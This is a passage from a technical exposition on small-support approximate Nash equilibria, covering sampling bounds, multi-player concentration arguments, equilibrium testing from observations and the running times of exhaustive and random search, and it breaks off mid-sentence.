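Most of the 500 places are needed only because each has equal probability. If unequal probabilities are allowed, three actions per player are enough to preserve both payoffs exactly. With y fixed, each of player 1's actions gives a point in the plane whose coordinates are the two players' payoffs. The payoffs at (x, y) are a weighted average of these points, so by Carathéodory's theorem they are also a weighted average of at most three of them. Replacing x by the corresponding mixture of at most three actions leaves both payoffs unchanged, and the same can then be done for player 2.

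Lipton and colleagues interpret their result in terms of a treaty between the players. If an equilibrium requires huge numbers of actions, the players might agree to use only short lists of actions that give them almost the same payoffs. Each player can watch for actions that are not on the other's list and abandon the treaty if one appears. Lipton and colleagues suggest that tacit agreements of this kind may explain why simple strategies often work well in practice.

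Such a treaty needs some means of enforcement. In the circular game, both players could agree always to play action 0. They would tie every time and earn 1/2 each, as in equilibrium, but either could earn 1 by switching to an action that beats 0. If they play only once, the other player finds out too late to respond. The treaty is more plausible in repeated play, where a player may lose more from ending the agreement than they gain from one successful deviation. Even then, watching for unlisted actions would not quickly reveal a player who plays only listed actions but favours some of them.

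Czumaj, Fasoulakis and Jurdziński (2014), in *Approximate well-supported Nash equilibria in symmetric bimatrix games*, prove a result between the payoff theorem and the equilibrium theorem. Starting from an equilibrium, they find lists of length k = ⌈2 ln(1/δ)/δ²⌉ such that every action on a player's list earns at least that player's equilibrium payoff minus δ. For δ = 0.1, k is 461. The length does not depend on m because the payoff guarantee covers only the actions on the lists, and there are at most 2k of those. Actions off the lists may do better, so the profile need not be an approximate equilibrium.

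It can still help to find one. In a symmetric game, where the two players have the same actions and interchangeable payoffs, there is always an equilibrium in which both use the same strategy and earn the same payoff v. Czumaj and colleagues treat two cases:

- If v is at most 1/2, some strategy holds every opposing action to 1/2 or less, and linear programming finds such a strategy quickly. When both players use it, no action can beat another by more than 1/2.
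- If v is greater than 1/2, some pair of short lists gives every listed action at least 1/2 − δ. No action can earn more than 1, so the error is at most 1/2 + δ.

The lists have constant length for a fixed δ, so trying all of them takes polynomial time. The method therefore finds a well-supported equilibrium with an error just above 1/2 in a symmetric game.

### Thinning a known equilibrium

The lecture notes call the sampling step a "thought experiment". The proof draws actions from an equilibrium that nobody has computed, and shows only that a suitable pair of lists exists. When there is no known equilibrium to sample from, the theorem is useful mainly because it limits how many profiles an exhaustive search must try.

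If an equilibrium is available, sampling is a practical way to find an approximate equilibrium that uses fewer actions. One draws the lists, checks the result and repeats if necessary. In the example with 1,000 actions and ε = 0.5, the guaranteed probability of success is only about 8% for lists of length 67, but it rises to one half at length 72 and 99% at length 104.

Kalyanaraman and Umans (2007), in *Algorithms for Playing Games with Limited Randomness*, remove the randomness from this procedure. They study players with few random bits. Choosing evenly among 1,000 actions takes about ten bits per play, and choosing from a list of 67 takes about six. But drawing the list uses far more bits than one play of the original strategy, so sampling doesn't help such a player unless the list can be reused many times.

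Their method first writes the equilibrium strategy as a long list of actions with nearly the right frequencies. It treats the entries as the points of an expander, a network in which each point has only a few neighbours but a random walk spreads out quickly. The actions met on a walk of order ln(m)/ε² steps form the short list. Averages along such a walk obey a bound similar to Hoeffding's, even though consecutive steps are not independent. Each point has few neighbours, so each step takes only a constant number of random bits, and the number of possible walks is at most m raised to a power of order 1/ε². A computer can check them all. On the payoff scale used here, the resulting profile is a 2ε-equilibrium.

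For a fixed ε the running time is polynomial, but the exponent grows like 1/ε². *Computing sparse approximations deterministically* (1996) gives an older algorithm for Althöfer's lemma that avoids this growth, with a running time polynomial in the matrix size and 1/ε. Restricting the matrix to actions in the equilibrium support preserves the best-reply argument, so the algorithm can reduce the support of each player's strategy in turn.

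The technique behind it is to build the list one action at a time while keeping a bound on future failures below 1. Suppose that we are thinning player 2's strategy y and have chosen t actions so far. For each action a of player 1, let D(a) be the sum, over the chosen actions b, of the differences u₁(a, b) − u₁(a, y). Give the unfinished list the score

Σ (e^(2εD(a)) + e^(−2εD(a))) · e^((k−t)ε²/2 − kε²),

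where the sum runs over player 1's m actions. Three facts make the score work:

- Before any choice, every D(a) is 0 and the score is 2m · e^(−kε²/2), which is below 1 if k > 2 ln(2m)/ε².
- If the next action came from y at random, the expected new score would be no higher than the current one, by the same estimate that proves Hoeffding's inequality. At least one action in the support of y therefore doesn't raise the score, and we choose that one.
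- When the list is complete, any payoff that is off by ε/2 or more contributes at least 1 to the score. The score is still below 1, so there is no such payoff.

Each step compares up to m candidates by checking how each one affects m payoffs. With 1,000 actions and ε = 0.5, the list has 61 places, so the whole calculation takes about 61 million payoff look-ups per player, which a computer can do quickly.

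For zero-sum games, the equilibrium doesn't have to be known in advance. Linear programming finds one in polynomial time, and Lipton and Young mention a later greedy algorithm that builds the short lists from the payoff matrix alone. *Sparse strategies for zero-sum matrix games* derives such an algorithm, which produces a short support as a by-product of how it builds the strategy. For other two-player games, all the thinning methods above take an exact equilibrium as input, and computing that equilibrium is the difficult part.

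## Sampling with many players

With two players, an action's payoff against a sampled opponent is the average of k independent numbers, one for each draw. With more players, it is an average over combinations of draws, one from each opponent's list. Many combinations share a draw, so their payoffs are not all independent, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly. Early workarounds needed lists whose length grows in proportion to n² or n. A later method reduces the growth to ln n by sorting the combinations into groups.

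### Combinations that share draws

Fix a player i and an action a, and suppose that each of the other n − 1 players has a list of k draws from their equilibrium strategy. As before, x is the exact equilibrium and x′ is the profile in which everyone chooses evenly from their list. There are k^(n−1) ways to pick one place on every opponent's list, and

uᵢ(a, x′₋ᵢ) = (1/k^(n−1)) · Σ uᵢ(a, the draws in those places),

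where the sum runs over all these combinations. The opponents draw independently of one another, so each term has the expected value uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ), and so does the average. What we need to know is how far the average is likely to be from this value. With two opponents and k = 100, its 10,000 terms come from only 200 draws, and each draw appears in 100 terms.

Treating the terms as independent can badly understate the error. Suppose action a pays 1 if player 2's coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, whatever player 3 does. The average of the 10,000 terms is then the share of heads in player 2's 100 tosses, which has a standard deviation of 0.05. With 10,000 independent tosses, the standard deviation would be 0.005.

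### Replacing one opponent at a time

Lipton and colleagues gave the first bound for n players. For every exact equilibrium and every

k ≥ 3n² ln(n²m)/ε²,

there is a k-uniform ε-equilibrium that gives each player a payoff within ε of their equilibrium payoff. They state this without a separate proof, but the method that we used for rounding supplies one. Replace the opponents' strategies by their lists one at a time. While only player j's strategy changes, the payoff from action a is an average of k independent numbers, one for each of player j's draws, so Hoeffding's inequality applies.

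The n − 1 replacements together may change the payoff by at most ε/2, so we allow each one an error of ε/(2(n − 1)). A given replacement exceeds this with probability at most

2e^(−kε²/(2(n−1)²)).

Each of the n·m payoffs must stay close to its original value through n − 1 replacements. Adding up the failure probabilities shows that k > 2(n − 1)² ln(2n(n − 1)m)/ε² is enough. This bound is always below that of Lipton and colleagues, and for n = 2 it equals the two-player bound 2 ln(4m)/ε².

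The square comes from assuming the worst case, in which all n − 1 errors have the same sign. Each error must then be n − 1 times smaller, which by Hoeffding's inequality requires a list (n − 1)² times longer. Lipton and colleagues concluded that they could guarantee logarithmic lists only if the number of players does not depend on the number of actions. They doubted that sampling could give a more general result.

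### Letting the errors cancel

The errors of different opponents are independent, so they usually partly cancel. The sum of n − 1 independent errors of similar size is typically about √(n − 1) times as large as one of them, which suggests that k need only grow in proportion to n. Hémon, de Rougemont and Santha obtained a bound of order n log m in 2008. Babichenko later derived the explicit value k = 8(n − 1)(ln n + ln m)/ε² by replacing each player with a large group of players.

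The crowd argument relies on a general fact about quantities that depend on many independent draws. McDiarmid's inequality is a sharp form of it. If a quantity depends on r independent draws, and changing any one of them changes the quantity by at most c, then it differs from its expected value by t or more with probability at most

2e^(−2t²/(rc²)).

There are r = (n − 1)k draws, and each fills one place on a list of k, so c = 1/k. For t = ε/2, the bound is 2e^(−kε²/(2(n−1))), so k > 2(n − 1) ln(2nm)/ε² is enough to make the sum of the bounds over all n·m payoffs less than 1.

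Hémon and colleagues also studied relative error, which measures a player's possible gain as a fraction of a payoff. The abstract of their paper, which Becker (2008) posted in *article pour SAGT 2008*, gives a sampling theorem for equilibria in which every player earns more than some amount g. The required support grows like 1/g, because a small absolute error is a large fraction of a small payoff. Without a lower limit on payoffs, approximate equilibria with small supports may not exist. The abstract reports a class of games in which the support must exceed m/(2(1 + ε)) actions.

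### Sorting the combinations into shifts

Babichenko and Peretz proved that every game with n players and m actions has a k-uniform ε-equilibrium for every

k ≥ 8(ln m + ln n − ln ε + ln 8)/ε².

The right-hand side equals 8 ln(8mn/ε)/ε². Their proof uses the same random lists as the earlier ones and differs only in how it estimates the error. We number the places on each list from 1 to k and treat the list as a circle, so that place 1 follows place k. If we start from any combination of places, one from each list, and move one place forward on every list at once, we return to the start after k moves, having visited k combinations.

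Within such a group, every place on every list occurs exactly once, so no two combinations share a draw. The group therefore consists of k independent profiles of the opponents, each distributed like a profile drawn from x₋ᵢ. Every combination belongs to exactly one group, and there are k^(n−2) groups.

For n = 3 and k = 3, the nine combinations form three groups, A, B and C. Suppose that players 2 and 3 toss fair coins and that player 1's action pays 1 if both land heads. Its true expected payoff is 1/4. If player 2's list is heads, heads, tails and player 3's is heads, tails, tails, the payoffs and groups are:

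| | Player 3, place 1: heads | Place 2: tails | Place 3: tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 2, place 1: heads** | 1 (A) | 0 (B) | 0 (C) |
| **Place 2: heads** | 1 (C) | 0 (A) | 0 (B) |
| **Place 3: tails** | 0 (B) | 0 (C) | 0 (A) |

Each group has one cell in every row and one in every column, so it uses each of the six draws once. The group averages are 1/3, 0 and 1/3. Their average is 2/9, which is the payoff against the two lists, (2/3) · (1/3).

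The rest of the proof bounds how often the groups are inaccurate. Call a group bad if its average differs from uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) by ε/4 or more. A group's average is an average of k independent numbers in [0,1], so Hoeffding's inequality with t = ε/4 shows that a given group is bad with probability at most

2e^(−kε²/8).

The expected share of bad groups is also at most 2e^(−kε²/8). This holds even though the groups all use the same draws and so are not independent, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent.

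The payoff against the lists is the average of all the group averages. A group that isn't bad is off by less than ε/4, and a bad one by at most 1, so the payoff's total error is at most ε/4 plus the share of bad groups. An error of ε/2 or more therefore requires the share of bad groups to be at least ε/4. Markov's inequality limits how often this happens: a quantity that is never negative reaches c with probability at most its expected value divided by c. Hence

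P( |uᵢ(a, x′₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ)| ≥ ε/2 ) ≤ 2e^(−kε²/8) / (ε/4) = (8/ε) · e^(−kε²/8).

The game has mn player-action pairs. The probability that at least one of their payoffs is off by ε/2 or more is at most (8mn/ε) · e^(−kε²/8), which is less than 1 when k > 8 ln(8mn/ε)/ε². For such k, some set of lists keeps all mn payoffs accurate to within ε/2.

The best-reply argument is then the same as for two players, so x′ is a well-supported ε-equilibrium, and each player's payoff is within ε/2 of their payoff at x. Czumaj, Fasoulakis and Jurdziński, in *Multi-player approximate Nash equilibria*, state the well-supported version as a separate theorem, with a bound of the same order.

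### A smaller constant

Because the proof uses Markov's inequality, it needs a tolerance of ε/4 within each group, which quadruples k, and an extra term −ln ε. A convexity argument, which Hoeffding used for other averages with overlapping terms, avoids both the factor of four and the extra term.

Let D be the error in the payoff, so that D is the average of the errors of the individual groups. The exponential function is convex, so for any λ > 0, e^(λD) is at most the average of e^(λ · error) over the groups. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality shows that each of these exponentials has an expected value of at most e^(λ²/(8k)), so the same is true of e^(λD). Applying Markov's inequality to e^(λD) gives

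P(D ≥ t) ≤ e^(λ²/(8k) − λt),

and choosing λ = 4kt turns the right-hand side into e^(−2kt²). The same bound holds for errors in the other direction. The average over all k^(n−1) combinations therefore obeys the same inequality as an average of k independent numbers. With t = ε/2 and mn payoffs to protect, it is enough that

k > 2 ln(2mn)/ε².

For two players this bound is again 2 ln(4m)/ε², so the two-player proof extends to any number of players without a larger constant. Apart from small differences inside the logarithm, the bound is larger by a factor of (n − 1)² if we replace one opponent at a time, and by a factor of n − 1 if we use McDiarmid's inequality.

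The following values of k are for ε = 0.1.

| Bound | 10 players, 10 actions | 100 players, 2 actions | 10 players, 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3n² ln(n²m)/ε² | 207,233 | 29,710,463 | 345,388 |
| 8(n − 1)(ln n + ln m)/ε² | 33,158 | 419,627 | 66,315 |
| 8 ln(8mn/ε)/ε² | 7,190 | 7,745 | 10,874 |
| 2 ln(2mn)/ε² | 1,060 | 1,199 | 1,981 |
| Rounding, (n − 1)m/(2ε) | 450 | 990 | 45,000 |

Rounding needs the smallest k in the first two games, even though its k grows in proportion to both n and m. With two actions per player and ε = 0.1, the bound of Babichenko and Peretz is smaller than the rounding bound only when there are at least about 960 players, and the bound with the smaller constant only when there are at least 126. Nobody could write out the payoffs of a general game with that many players, since even 126 players with two actions each have 2^126 action profiles.

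The lists in the first two games are also much longer than the number of actions, so the theorem doesn't limit the support there. The limit matters in games with many actions, such as the third game when we use the bound 2 ln(2mn)/ε² and allow a larger error. With ε = 0.5, that bound gives k = 80, so each of the ten players can ignore at least 920 of their 1,000 actions.

### An inequality for independent inputs

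The proof never uses the fact that the numbers are payoffs. Babichenko and colleagues therefore isolate the estimate as a general inequality and call it a key technical contribution of their work. Let f be a function with values in [0,1] that depends on any number of independent random inputs. Replace the distribution of each input by the uniform distribution on k draws from it. Then the expected value of f changes by t or more with probability at most

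(4/t) · e^(−kt²/2).

Their appendix uses a weaker form of Hoeffding's inequality, which gives only e^(−kt²/8). The standard form, as in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, gives the exponent above, and the convexity argument improves the whole bound to 2e^(−2kt²).

The number of inputs doesn't appear in any of these bounds. Because the payoff stays between 0 and 1, the opponents cannot all contribute a large amount of variation, even if there are 100 of them. For example, suppose an action pays 1 only if all 100 opponents choose their first action, which each does with probability 0.99. The expected payoff is 0.99^100, or about 0.366. Any one opponent can reduce the payoff to 0, but does so with probability only 0.01. With a list of 100 draws for each opponent, the sampled payoff is a product of 100 observed frequencies, and its standard deviation is about 0.037. If we instead drew 100 complete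 profiles and averaged their payoffs, the standard deviation would be about 0.048.

Grouping by shifts also works with other inequalities for independent samples. Levy (2022), in *Uniformly Supported Approximate Equilibria in Families of Games*, uses this grouping for games with very large or infinite action sets, where adding up a failure probability for each action gives no useful bound. Levy replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a theorem that bounds the errors of a family of averages all at once. The length of the lists then depends on the family's pseudo-dimension d, a measure of its complexity.

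Given a set of the opponents' profiles and a payoff threshold for each profile, each of a player's actions splits the set into the profiles against which it earns at least the threshold and the rest. The player's d is the size of the largest set that the player's actions split in every possible way for some choice of thresholds. A set of d profiles has 2^d splits and each action gives only one, so a player with m actions has d ≤ log₂ m. But d can be small even if there are infinitely many actions.

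If d is the largest value for any player, lists of length on the order of (d ln(1/ε) + ln n)/ε² keep all the payoffs accurate. Levy applies this to games in which polynomial equations and inequalities describe the action sets and the payoffs. If we fix compact action sets, ε, and limits on the number and degree of the polynomials needed to describe the payoffs, one support size is enough for every game within those limits.

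### Testing for equilibrium from a few observations

The draws so far have been hypothetical, but Babichenko and colleagues point out that real players produce such draws whenever they play. Suppose the players repeat a game k times, each drawing an action independently from their own fixed mixed strategy every time. An observer knows the payoffs and sees the actions, but not the strategies. The observed frequencies are then exactly the lists of the theorem.

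If the players are at an exact equilibrium, Babichenko and colleagues show that the frequencies form an ε-equilibrium with probability greater than 1 − α for every

k > 8 ln(8mn/(αε))/ε².

Halving the risk α adds only 8 ln(2)/ε² observations, or about 555 for ε = 0.1.

A useful test must also detect players who are not near an equilibrium. No finite number of observations can reliably separate a profile that just meets the definition of a δ-equilibrium from one that just misses it, so the test needs some slack. Babichenko and colleagues require it to accept any δ-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − α, and to reject with the same probability any profile that is not a (δ + ε)-equilibrium. Between the two, either answer is allowed. Their test computes the frequencies and accepts if these form a (δ + ε/2)-equilibrium. It meets the requirements if

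k > 72 ln(24n(m + 1)/(αε))/ε².

To see why, consider what a player could gain by switching to action a. The observer estimates this gain as the payoff of a against the opponents' frequencies, minus the payoff of the player's own frequencies against them. Three errors can enter:

- The payoff of a changes when the opponents' frequencies replace their strategies.
- The player's own frequencies may favour better or worse actions than the player's strategy does.
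- The payoffs of the player's own actions also change when the opponents' frequencies replace their strategies.

With k observations, the probability is at least 1 − α that all errors of these kinds are below ε/6, in which case every estimated gain is within ε/2 of the true one. At a δ-equilibrium, no true gain exceeds δ, so no estimate exceeds δ + ε/2 and the test accepts. If the profile is not a (δ + ε)-equilibrium, some true gain exceeds δ + ε, so its estimate exceeds δ + ε/2 and the test rejects.

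The second error did not arise in the existence proofs because, at an exact equilibrium, all the actions a player uses have the same expected payoff, however often each one appears in the sample. Away from equilibrium, these frequencies affect the player's payoff, so the test has to control m + 1 numbers per player rather than m.

For ten players with ten actions each, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the bound is about 94,900 observations. The convexity argument lowers it to 18 ln(2n(m + 1)/α)/ε², or about 15,100. This game has ten billion action profiles, so if the players randomised evenly over all their actions, an observer of 15,100 rounds would almost certainly not see any profile twice. The observer could still estimate each player's incentives to within 0.1.

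General statistical tests need far more data because they measure the distance between distributions. Babichenko and colleagues compare their test with checking whether a sample comes from one known distribution over d outcomes. For total variation distance, a check that ignores the players' independence needs on the order of √d observations. A game has d = m^n profiles, so for 20 players with ten actions each, √d is ten billion. The published bound for the incentive test, with the same ε and α as before, is just under 100,000.

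Babichenko and colleagues have experimental economics in mind, where each observation costs money. The main obstacle there is the assumption that players' strategies are fixed and rounds are independent. Subjects who learn as they play change their strategies, so the overall frequencies of their actions may not match their strategies in any particular round. The assumption is more plausible when separate groups each play the game once, provided the people in each role are alike.

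The same bounds bear on how stable an equilibrium is when players learn by observation. Suppose everyone plays an exact equilibrium but knows the opponents' strategies only from the action frequencies observed so far. In the first few rounds, these frequencies may make another action look much better, and an impatient player may switch to it. After on the order of (ln m + ln n)/ε² rounds, no player sees a possible gain of more than ε, except with a fixed small probability.

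In an abstract model of an ecosystem, the draws happen only once, at birth. Each player is a species, each action is a trait such as size or colour, and every newborn receives a trait at random. A mixed strategy describes the mix of traits in a species, and k is the number of its members. The theorem shows how large the populations must be for the traits animals are born with to form an approximate equilibrium. A population game models this in more detail by treating every animal as a player and members of the same species as identical players. The well-supported form of the theorem also applies to this game, so with high probability no animal would gain more than ε from having a different trait.

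## Exhaustive search and its running time

With an explicit bound on k, we can work out how long the exhaustive search takes. The computer sets k to the smaller of the rounding bound (n − 1)m/(2ε), rounded up, and the smallest whole number above 2 ln(2mn)/ε². It then tests each k-uniform profile against the mn pure deviations until it finds a profile that passes, which the theorem guarantees exists. The search needs little memory because the computer can generate each profile from the one before it.

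A direct test reads each of the N payoffs once, weights it by the opponents' probabilities and adds up the results, which takes about n · N multiplications. Since n is at most log₂ N, one test takes less than N² steps. With two players it takes fewer steps, because the opponent's list contains at most k different actions. For m = 1,000 and k = 67, a test needs at most 2mk = 134,000 of the two million payoffs. The running time therefore depends almost entirely on the number of candidates.

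### Counting the candidates

The exact number of k-uniform profiles is C(m+k−1, k)^n, but two upper bounds are easier to work with. If we describe a strategy by a list of its k actions, there are m choices for each place, so there are at most m^(nk) profiles. This bound counts a strategy once for each order of its list. If we instead record how often each action appears, there are k + 1 possible tallies for each action, from 0 to k, so there are at most (k+1)^(nm) profiles. This bound includes tallies that don't add up to k.

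The list bound is smaller whenever k ≤ m. When k is larger than m, the tally bound is smaller, apart from a few cases with very small numbers. Here are two games with ε = 0.5:

| | 2 players, 1,000 actions, k = 67 | 20 players, 2 actions, k = 36 |
|---|---|---|
| List bound, m^(nk) | 10^402 | 6 · 10^216 |
| Tally bound, (k+1)^(nm) | 10^3,665 | 5 · 10^62 |
| Exact number of profiles | 6 · 10^214 | 2 · 10^31 |

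### From counts to running times

We write O(log m) for a quantity that grows at most in proportion to log m. With two players, k is about 2 ln(4m)/ε², so the list bound m^(2k) is

m^(O(log m/ε²)).

Testing each candidate multiplies this by a fixed power of m, which only changes the constant in the exponent. In 2003, Lipton and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, this search was the first algorithm to find ε-equilibria in less than exponential time.

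For more players, we compare the number of candidates with the input size N = n·m^n. Since m^n is less than N, the list bound m^(nk) is less than N^k. The exponent is therefore at most k, and a shorter list gives a faster search. For the rest of this derivation, ε is fixed.

- **Any game.** The sampling bound gives k = O(log m + log n), which is at most O(log N). The search therefore takes N^(O(log N)) steps.
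- **m at most a fixed power of n.** In this case log m is at most a constant times log n, so k = O(log n). Every game has n ≤ log₂ N, so log n ≤ log log N, and the search takes N^(O(log log N)) steps.
- **m constant.** The tally bound is (k+1)^(nm) = 2^(nm·log₂(k+1)). Since 2^n is less than N, this is less than N^(m·log₂(k+1)). With k = O(log n), the logarithm of k is O(log log n), so the search takes N^(O(log log log N)) steps.

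Babichenko and Peretz derive the bound for m polynomial in n, and Babichenko and colleagues derive both faster bounds. Both results also appear in the abstract of *Simple approximate equilibria in large games* (2014).

The earlier bounds on k gave much slower searches for games with many players. Babichenko puts the search of Lipton and colleagues at m^(n³ log m) steps, and his own at m^(n² log m). The latter is N^(O(log N)), because n log m is at most log N. If m is a power of n, the newer bound reduces the exponent from O(log N) to O(log log N), which is an exponential improvement. The improvement is smaller when m grows faster than any power of n. If m = 2^n, then log₂ N is about n² and k = O(n), which gives N^(O(√(log N))).

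In the game with 20 players and two actions, N is about 21 million. The values of log₂ N, log₂ log₂ N and log₂ log₂ log₂ N are about 24, 4.6 and 2.2, but these are not the actual exponents, because O(·) omits constants and the dependence on ε. The exact count of 2 · 10^31 is about N^4.3.

When m is constant, rounding gives only a bound of N^(O(log log N)), because its k grows in proportion to n. For moderate numbers of players, its search may still be shorter. With 20 players, two actions and ε = 0.1, rounding needs k = 190 and sampling needs k = 877, so the rounding grid has about 4 · 10^45 candidates and the sampling grid about 7 · 10^58.

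### What a smaller error costs

In the sampling bound, halving ε makes k four times as large. For two players k is in the exponent, so the list bound rises to its fourth power. The exact number of candidates grows somewhat more slowly, because longer lists have more orderings that give the same strategy. For 1,000 actions per player, the numbers are:

| ε | k | k-uniform strategies per player |
|---|---|---|
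| 0.5 | 67 | 10^107 |
| 0.25 | 266 | 10^281 |
| 0.125 | 1,062 | 10^618 |

A player with 1,000 actions has about 10^301 possible supports. Once ε is as small as 0.125, the grid contains far more strategies than that, so searching all pairs of supports for an exact equilibrium is shorter than searching the grid for an approximate one.

With many players and few actions, reducing ε increases the number of candidates less sharply, because k is in the base of the tally bound. If each player has two actions, a grid four times as fine has at most 4^n times as many profiles, and 4^n is less than N². For the 20-player game, reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.25 increases the number of candidates from 2 · 10^31 to about 10^43.

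For two players, *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) gives evidence that no algorithm can do much better than 1/ε² in the exponent as ε shrinks. Bernasconi and colleagues compare equilibrium search with a simpler problem to explain that the log m in the exponent comes from checking every deviation. A grid of m^(O(1/ε)) points, which is polynomial in m for fixed ε, is enough to find the approximate minimum of a single polynomial of fixed degree and bounded range over one player's mixed strategies. For f such functions at once, they use a candidate set with m^(O(log f/ε²)) members, and in a two-player game f is proportional to m.

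### A search with 1,000 actions

The entry for ε = 0.5 is easy to check. The number of 67-uniform strategies on 1,000 actions is

C(1,066, 67) = (1,000 · 1,001 · … · 1,066)/67!.

The numerator is about 8.7 · 10^201 and the denominator about 3.6 · 10^94, so each player has about 2.4 · 10^107 strategies on the grid. A machine that tested 10^18 pairs of strategies every second would need almost 10^197 seconds to test them all, while the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

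Using a different version of the theorem does not make this practical. With the 2003 constant, k is 332 and each player has about 10^323 strategies. With the sharper bound that treats the two lists separately, k is 61 and the number falls to about 10^100.

The theorem thus describes how the search grows with the number of actions. If that number doubles to 2,000, k rises only to 72 and the number of strategies per player rises to about 10^134, while the number of supports rises from 10^301 to 10^602.

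### Large errors in polynomial time

An error of 0.5 doesn't require a search. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, in *Progress in Approximate Nash Equilibria*, recall that every two-player game has a 0.5-equilibrium with at most two actions per player, and that a polynomial-time algorithm finds one. The algorithm picks any action a for player 1, then finds player 2's best reply b to a, and player 1's best reply c to b. In the equilibrium, player 2 plays b, and player 1 plays a and c with probability 1/2 each.

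Player 1 already plays c, the best reply to b, half the time, so switching can raise player 1's expected payoff by at most 1/2. Player 2 cannot improve on b when player 1 plays a, and can gain at most 1 when player 1 plays c, so player 2's expected gain is also at most 1/2. With 1,000 actions per player, finding b and c takes about 2,000 payoff look-ups.

More elaborate methods reach smaller errors. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for two players that achieves any error above about 0.3095. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an algorithm for three players that achieves any error above 1/2.

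Hémon, de Rougemont and Santha give a method for adding a player that turns an error of α into 1/(2 − α). Applied repeatedly to the three-player algorithm, it gives errors just above 2/3 for four players, 3/4 for five and 8/9 for ten. These algorithms run in polynomial time for any fixed number of players, but the guaranteed error gets closer to the trivial error of 1 with each added player. Exhaustive search works for every ε > 0, which is its main advantage over them.

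### Listing supports instead of strategies

For two players, the search can list sets of actions and leave the probabilities to linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. Choose a set S of actions for player 1 and a set T for player 2, each with at most k members. We want probabilities x on S and y on T such that

- u₁(a, y) ≥ u₁(c, y) − ε for every a in S and every action c of player 1,
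- u₂(x, b) ≥ u₂(x, d) − ε for every b in T and every action d of player 2.

Any solution is a well-supported ε-equilibrium. Player 1's conditions involve only y and player 2's involve only x, so no condition contains a product of unknowns and the problem is a linear program. Czumaj and colleagues use the same observation to find well-supported strategies when they know the supports. With ε = 0, the method becomes the exact search over pairs of supports, which *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) describes in this form.

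This search also always succeeds, because the sampling proof shows that some pair of sets with at most k actions each has a solution. With 1,000 actions and k = 67, each player has about 3 · 10^105 such sets, about 80 times fewer than the strategies on the grid. This saves little time, because solving a linear program takes longer than testing a profile.

Allowing unequal probabilities helps because a few actions with the right probabilities may form an equilibrium that a k-uniform strategy could match only with a long list. If we try the smallest sets first, we find such an equilibrium early. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) uses this approach to look for exact equilibria in games whose payoffs are random zeros and ones. Trying all pairs of supports with ℓ actions each takes m^(2ℓ) steps times a fixed power of m. If no small support works, the method switches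 to the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which always finds an exact equilibrium but can take exponential time.

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou point out that listing supports takes polynomial time if every positive probability in some equilibrium is at least a constant δ. Each player's support in that equilibrium then has at most 1/δ actions, so the search takes m^(O(1/δ)) steps.

With three or more players the conditions are no longer linear, but testing k-uniform profiles still works, because their probabilities are known numbers.

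### Choosing among equilibria

If the search continues after finding one k-uniform ε-equilibrium, it finds all of them. For every exact equilibrium, at least one of these ε-equilibria has payoffs within ε/2 of the exact equilibrium's payoffs.

When the two friends choose a restaurant, with their payoffs halved to fit into [0,1], the exact equilibria give them 1 and 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or 1/3 each. A search that stops at the first approximate equilibrium it finds may return one close to the worst of these. If it checks the whole list and keeps the approximate equilibrium with the highest total payoff, that total will be at least 1.5 − ε, because each friend's payoff can fall short by at most ε/2. Finding the exact equilibrium with the highest total payoff is much harder in general. Lipton and colleagues note that it is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would lead to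 polynomial-time algorithms for many other problems that nobody expects to have them.

The approximate equilibrium with the highest total payoff need not be close to any exact equilibrium. Suppose that two players each get 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 0.65 and leaves the other with 0. In the only exact equilibrium, both defect, and their payoffs total 0.2. With ε = 0.1, mutual cooperation is also an ε-equilibrium, because neither player can gain more than 0.05 by defecting. An exhaustive search for the highest total would therefore return mutual cooperation, with a total of 1.2.

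For some purposes, any ε-equilibrium is enough. Lipton and colleagues describe a class of games, due to Vetta, in which every exact equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible social value. They extend this result to ε-equilibria, which achieve at least half of the best value minus nε. The first profile the search finds therefore has this guarantee, even if no exact equilibrium is close to it.

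### Random search

The search can also draw its candidates at random. It fills each of the nk places on the players' lists with an action chosen uniformly from the m available, tests the resulting profile, and repeats until it finds an ε-equilibrium. If one in r of the m^(nk) possible sets of lists forms an ε-equilibrium, this takes r tries on average.

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou show that random search is fast for two-player games with an equilibrium that spreads its probability thinly. Suppose that no action in the equilibrium has probability above c/m for some constant c. Their argument compares drawing lists from the equilibrium, which the search cannot do, with drawing them uniformly:

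1. If k is slightly larger than the existence proof requires, lists drawn from the equilibrium form an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1/2.
2. Any particular pair of lists appears in such a draw with probability at most (c/m)^(2k).
3. At least (1/2) · (m/c)^(2k) different pairs must therefore be successful, or their probabilities could not add up to 1/2.
4. Since there are m^(2k) pairs in all, a uniform draw succeeds with probability at least 1/(2c^(2k)).

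The expected number of tries is at most 2c^(2k). When k is of order (log m)/ε², this bound is m^(O((log c)/ε²)), which is polynomial in m for fixed c and ε. Babichenko extends the result to any fixed number of players.

The constant c matters a great deal in practice. With 1,000 actions and ε = 0.5, k = 72 is enough for the first step. If both players randomise evenly over some of their actions in equilibrium, the bounds are:

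| Actions each player uses | c | Bound on expected tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 900 | 1.11 | 8 million |
| 500 | 2 | 4 · 10^43 |
| 100 | 10 | 2 · 10^144 |

A computer can easily make eight million tries. Once the equilibrium leaves out half of the actions, however, the guarantee is useless in practice.

### The entropy bound

The argument above uses only the largest probability in the equilibrium, so one action that is too likely can ruin the bound. Babichenko and Peretz replace this probability with the equilibrium's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability overall:

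H = −Σ xᵢ(a) · log₂ xᵢ(a),

where the sum runs over all players i and the actions a in their supports. The entropy is 0 if every player uses a pure strategy, and it reaches its maximum of n log₂ m if all of them randomise evenly over all their actions. Babichenko and Peretz show that the expected number of tries is at most

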